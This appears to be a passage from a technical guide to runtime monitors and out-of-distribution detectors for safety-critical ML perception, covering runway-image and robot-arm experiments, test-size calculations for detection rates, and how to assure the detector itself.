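Together the monitors reduced the residual hazard by almost half, from 0.202 to 0.105. But they rejected 41% of all images, including 39% of those the network had handled correctly. Of the outputs they accepted, 17.7% were still wrong. Rejecting 41% of the images at random would have achieved a safety gain of 0.082, not far below the monitors' gain of 0.097.

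The ODD check and the input check account for most of this disappointing result. The model was hardly more likely to err on an image that either check flagged than on a randomly chosen one. The ODD check still worked as intended, since every image it rejected lay outside the cone. It would pass a requirement to detect images outside the ODD but badly fail a requirement to detect images outside the model scope.

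The three monitors' combined safety gain comes close to the sum of their individual gains, and Dario and colleagues conclude from this that the monitors complement one another. This is not enough to show that each monitor specialises in errors the others miss, because three monitors that caught errors independently, each at its own rate, would together have reached a gain of about 0.10.

In a second test, the team degraded the images in five ways at three strengths, producing 15 more versions of the test set. It left the navigation data unchanged, so the ODD check could not react. These are some of the results for the input check, as shares of all images:

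| Degradation | Network errors | Errors missed by the check | Correct outputs rejected | Total rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, mild | 31.9% | 0% | 67.9% | 99.8% |
| Gaussian noise, strong | 81.6% | 0% | 18.4% | 100% |
| Fog, strong | 29.3% | 1.2% | 66.6% | 94.7% |
| Defocus blur, mild | 24.6% | 17.3% | 26.7% | 34.0% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 19.4% |

Under Gaussian noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount, the check missed no errors at any strength, but only because it rejected practically every image, which is no safer than switching the network off. Dario and colleagues consider such a high rejection rate acceptable because these degradations are rare. That is reasonable for a faulty camera, but less so at an airport where fog is common, since even the strongest fog raised the network's error rate only from 20% to 29%.

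The medium frosted blur is more worrying because it almost doubled the error rate, but the check rejected 19.4% of the images, practically the same share as without any blur. The edge value had perfectly separated blurred images from sharp ones in DLR's flights, so good results with one kind of blur are little evidence that the check will detect another.

The box monitor was the most selective of the three on the original images. Under the strongest noise, which also disturbs the network values it relies on, it caught only 6% of the errors, down from 20%. Dario and colleagues judge that the monitors' availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

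### Whether the alarm comes in time

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, measured how often an alarm comes early enough to help. They used a simulated robot arm that had learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning) to carry a box to a target. It succeeded in 99 of 100 trials under its training conditions. They then ran 100 trials with each of five changes: a larger box, a heavier box, a sphere instead of a box, a box near the edge of the table, and a moving box. In 198 of these 500 trials, the object fell to the floor or dropped more than 10 cm onto the table, which they counted as a critical event.

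Of the three detectors compared, one measured the distance to the nearest familiar state, one predicted the next few states, and one modelled how the arm and box should respond to each action. All three scored well at recognising the changed conditions, with average AUROCs of 0.89 or 0.90.

Haider and colleagues then fixed the thresholds so that each detector accepted 99% of familiar states. To find the last moment at which an alarm could have helped, they replayed every critical trial, stopping the arm one step earlier each time until the fall no longer happened. On average over the five changes, the detectors raised the alarm by that moment for 52%, 55% and 65% of the critical events. Their false positive rates were 81% to 85%.

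Many of those false positives occurred when conditions had changed but the arm coped with them. Under a requirement that names the training domain, they would count as detections. The low rate of timely alarms is harder to excuse. A heavy box looks normal until the arm tries to move it, and with that box the detector that modelled the arm's movement raised the alarm in time for 43% of the critical events. The other two did so for only 10% and 13%, although their AUROCs were almost the same.

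The fallback also limited how many critical events even a perfect detector could have prevented. Stopping the arm could have prevented 151 of the 198 critical events, but only 27 of the 68 with the moving box. These figures from one simulated task do not predict the figures for a car, but developers can use the same method to find the deadline for an alarm in each dangerous recording.

### How many test cases are enough

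If a detector's true detection rate is d, the chance that it catches all of n independent cases is dⁿ. A test without misses therefore shows with 95% confidence that the rate is above d if

dⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln d.

For the 91.5% derived from the hazard budget, n is 34. For the stricter 97% in the requirement, it is 99. The same reasoning applies to false alarms. If the developer wants to allow some failures, the test has to be longer:

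| Failures allowed | Cases for 91.5% detection | Cases for 97% detection | Driving for one false alarm in 3,600 segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 | 99 | 30 hours |
| 1 | 54 | 157 | 47 hours |
| 2 | 72 | 208 | 63 hours |

The shortest test is rarely the best choice. A detector that catches 99% of cases has only a 37% chance of passing a test of 99 cases that allows no misses. If the developer tests 208 cases and allows two misses, the chance rises to about 65%. The developer must choose the number of cases and allowed misses before seeing any results. If a team can retest with new data after each failure, for up to five tests in total, a detector just below the required detection rate has a 23% chance of passing at least once, instead of 5%.

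Clause 4 also requires the detector to flag 97% of the segments that the recogniser misreads. In the example, the recogniser misreads 20% of foggy segments, so the team needs about 500 foggy segments to obtain 99 misread ones. It misreads 60% of segments with unlisted signs, so 165 of those are enough. Clause 7 limits dangerous outcomes to 1.5% of flagged segments outside the domain. To verify this, the team needs 199 such segments with no dangerous outcomes.

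### Why 34 cases can mislead

These numbers are harder to reach than they look, because the cases must be independent. Thirty-four segments from one fog bank take less than six minutes to record, but they are so alike that they count as little more than one case. Similarly, the 2,212 test images in the runway experiment came from only 79 runways. The developer should count fog banks and sign types rather than segments.

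Consecutive misses are more dangerous than isolated ones. Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Monitoring of AI Models*, argue that a well-designed system tolerates a single wrong output, so the main risk comes from errors that persist. Testers should report the longest run of misses as well as the detection rate, because a hundred isolated misses and a hundred consecutive ones give the same rate.

Even with independent cases, the result applies only to the mix of cases in the test. The detector that catches all fog but only 66% of unlisted signs has a 19% chance of catching all 34 cases if 30 are fog and four are unlisted signs. The team would then claim more than 91.5% detection for a detector that misses about a third of unlisted signs. Testing each kind separately solves this, but requires 34 or 99 cases of each kind.

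Testing the detector on some kinds of departure does not show how well it detects other kinds, however many cases the test includes. Suppose the detector catches 97% of departures of the sampled kinds, and the other kinds make up a share s of all departures. It might catch none of those, so the overall rate is only certain to be at least 0.97(1 − s), which stays above 91.5% only if s is below 5.7%. The team can estimate s by reviewing randomly chosen drives and sorting the departures by kind. If 10 of 200 departures are the only examples of their kind, the Good-Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, is that about 5% of future departures will belong to kinds not yet seen. People have to do this review because the detector would leave out the departures it cannot recognise.

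The false alarm rate is more trustworthy than the detection rate, because the team can sample its own domain. But 30 hours of sunny weather in one town are no more representative of that domain than one fog bank is of the conditions outside it. For example, the runway team calibrated its input check on 22 runways, with cut-offs of around 1% for each property, and the check then rejected 19% of the images of new runways.

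### Choosing the departures to test

A list of conditions can look complete and still omit an obvious one. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) checked test images for a network that marks railway tracks. The images covered 712 of 714 possible pairs of labels, or 99.7%, but there was no label for fog. When they added artificial fog, the network's score for marking the tracks fell from 57.7% to 43.9%.

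Their remedy is based on software testing, where engineers look for known classes of defect, such as division by zero. The team picks one measure of the test data, such as how many combinations of conditions they cover, and adds data to fill any gaps. It then checks whether the new data lower the model's measured performance. If so, the data have exposed a weakness, and the team repeats the process with another measure.

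In a second trial, a network missed 3.3% of stop signs in ordinary images and 32.6% in artificial snow. After a monitor removed suspicious images, the network missed 7.9% of the signs in the remaining snowy images. The monitor helped much less against deliberate attacks, reducing the error rate from 25.8% to about 22%. Sahu and Carlan suggest treating errors that get past the monitor as a measure of the remaining risk, which is the idea behind residual hazard. They do not report how many correct outputs the monitor rejected, so its effect on availability is unknown.

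A test image can be difficult without being relevant to real driving. The same network missed 98.3% of stop signs in images that software had altered to produce unusual internal values, but such images may never occur on the road. Sahu and Carlan want teams to check whether an artificial attack could occur within the ODD. Hard cases help find weaknesses, but recordings from ordinary driving are needed to estimate how often those weaknesses matter.

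Haider and colleagues acknowledge that their five changes stopped being "unknown unknowns" as soon as they had defined them, and the same is true of any outliers chosen for a test. Keeping some kinds of departure secret from the developers partly solves this problem. If the developers prepare for fog and unlisted signs, independent testers could use smoke, stickers on signs and a scratched lens. Good results would show that the detector can handle some kinds it was not built for. To extend the 91.5% claim to unseen kinds in general, the testers would need at least 34 randomly drawn *kinds*, and nobody has a complete list to draw them from.

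Independent testing is useful even for known kinds of out-of-domain input. Kaakai and Raffi describe a monitor for an ML component that Renault used to inspect welds. The monitor checked the component's images for unusual brightness and blur. The French testing institute LNE evaluated it on 11,000 randomly selected images, expecting an alarm for medium or strong disturbance and none for slight disturbance. The monitor caught between 90% and 100% of the disturbed images, depending on the test, but raised too many false alarms. Its developers planned to revise it.

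### Detections as a release criterion

Once a detector has passed its tests, its alarms can provide evidence about the rest of the system. Henriksson and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection as Support for Autonomous Driving Safety Lifecycle*, propose using the frequency of novel inputs as one criterion for deciding whether the software is ready for release. For the sign recogniser, the share f of segments that the detector flags on test drives is

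f = q · d + (1 − q) · α,

where q is the share of segments outside the domain, d the detection rate and α the false alarm rate. If the detector flags 3% of the segments, q is about 3.1%. The developers had assumed 2%, so they would have to derive their rates again before releasing the car.

The order of these steps matters because a detector that never flags anything would make any car look ready for release. The calculation also assumes that d applies to the departures on the test drives, including kinds that nobody sampled.

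The same paper proposes using novel inputs to choose and extend the ODD. If the detectors in a fleet keep flagging light snow, for example, the developers can label those images, train the recogniser on them and then declare light snow part of the ODD. From then on, an alarm in light snow is a false alarm, and images of light snow can no longer serve as test outliers. The developers need a new threshold and new tests at the edge of the larger ODD.

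### Assurance of the detector itself

A learned detector is another ML component, with its own training data and undetected errors. Critics can therefore object that it only moves the problem, and that the detector would need a second detector. Cheng and colleagues call for more rigour in a detector than in the component it checks, which strengthens the objection.

One option is to build the detector without machine learning where possible. The weld monitor used reviewable rules for brightness and blur, and treated the inspection model as a black box. Kaakai and Raffi list design principles from a French industrial programme, including that a monitor should be only as sophisticated as the criticality of the monitored function requires. But rules cover only the conditions someone has listed, and the runway experiment shows that even simple rules can reject far too many inputs.

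The other reply is that the developers only have to show that the detector catches the named kinds of departure at the stated rates, not that it is right about every possible input. Tests can show this whether the detector contains rules or a neural network, so no second detector is necessary. This answers the objection for fog and unlisted signs, but not for departures that nobody has named. For those, the cautious course is still to give a learned detector no credit in the calculation, as Kläs and colleagues do.

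Another French principle is that the monitor and the model must not share a cause of failure that endangers the system. If the recogniser misreads every segment that the detector misses, the residual hazard rises from 0.067% to 0.109% of all segments, which exceeds the budget even though the detector still meets its 97% requirement. The second half of clause 4 guards against such shared failures, and the box monitor's collapse under strong noise shows that they can happen.

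The safety case needs more than test results. According to Haider and colleagues, confidence in a detector depends on three things: whether the developers understand which unknown situations can arise, whether the evidence shows that the detector recognises them, and whether the detector, its threshold and the fallback together reduce failures. The 99 cases address only the second. Reviewed drives and the hazard analysis support the first, and tests of the complete vehicle support the third.

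The detector must also not harm the system, either by rejecting correct outputs or by failing without any outward sign. Clause 9 covers a detector that produces no result, but not one that is stuck on "familiar" and keeps producing results. To catch this failure, the car could regularly send the detector a stored image of dense fog and treat a missing alarm as a fault. Testers can then force the detector into each failure state (no result, stuck on "familiar", stuck on "unfamiliar") and check what the car does.
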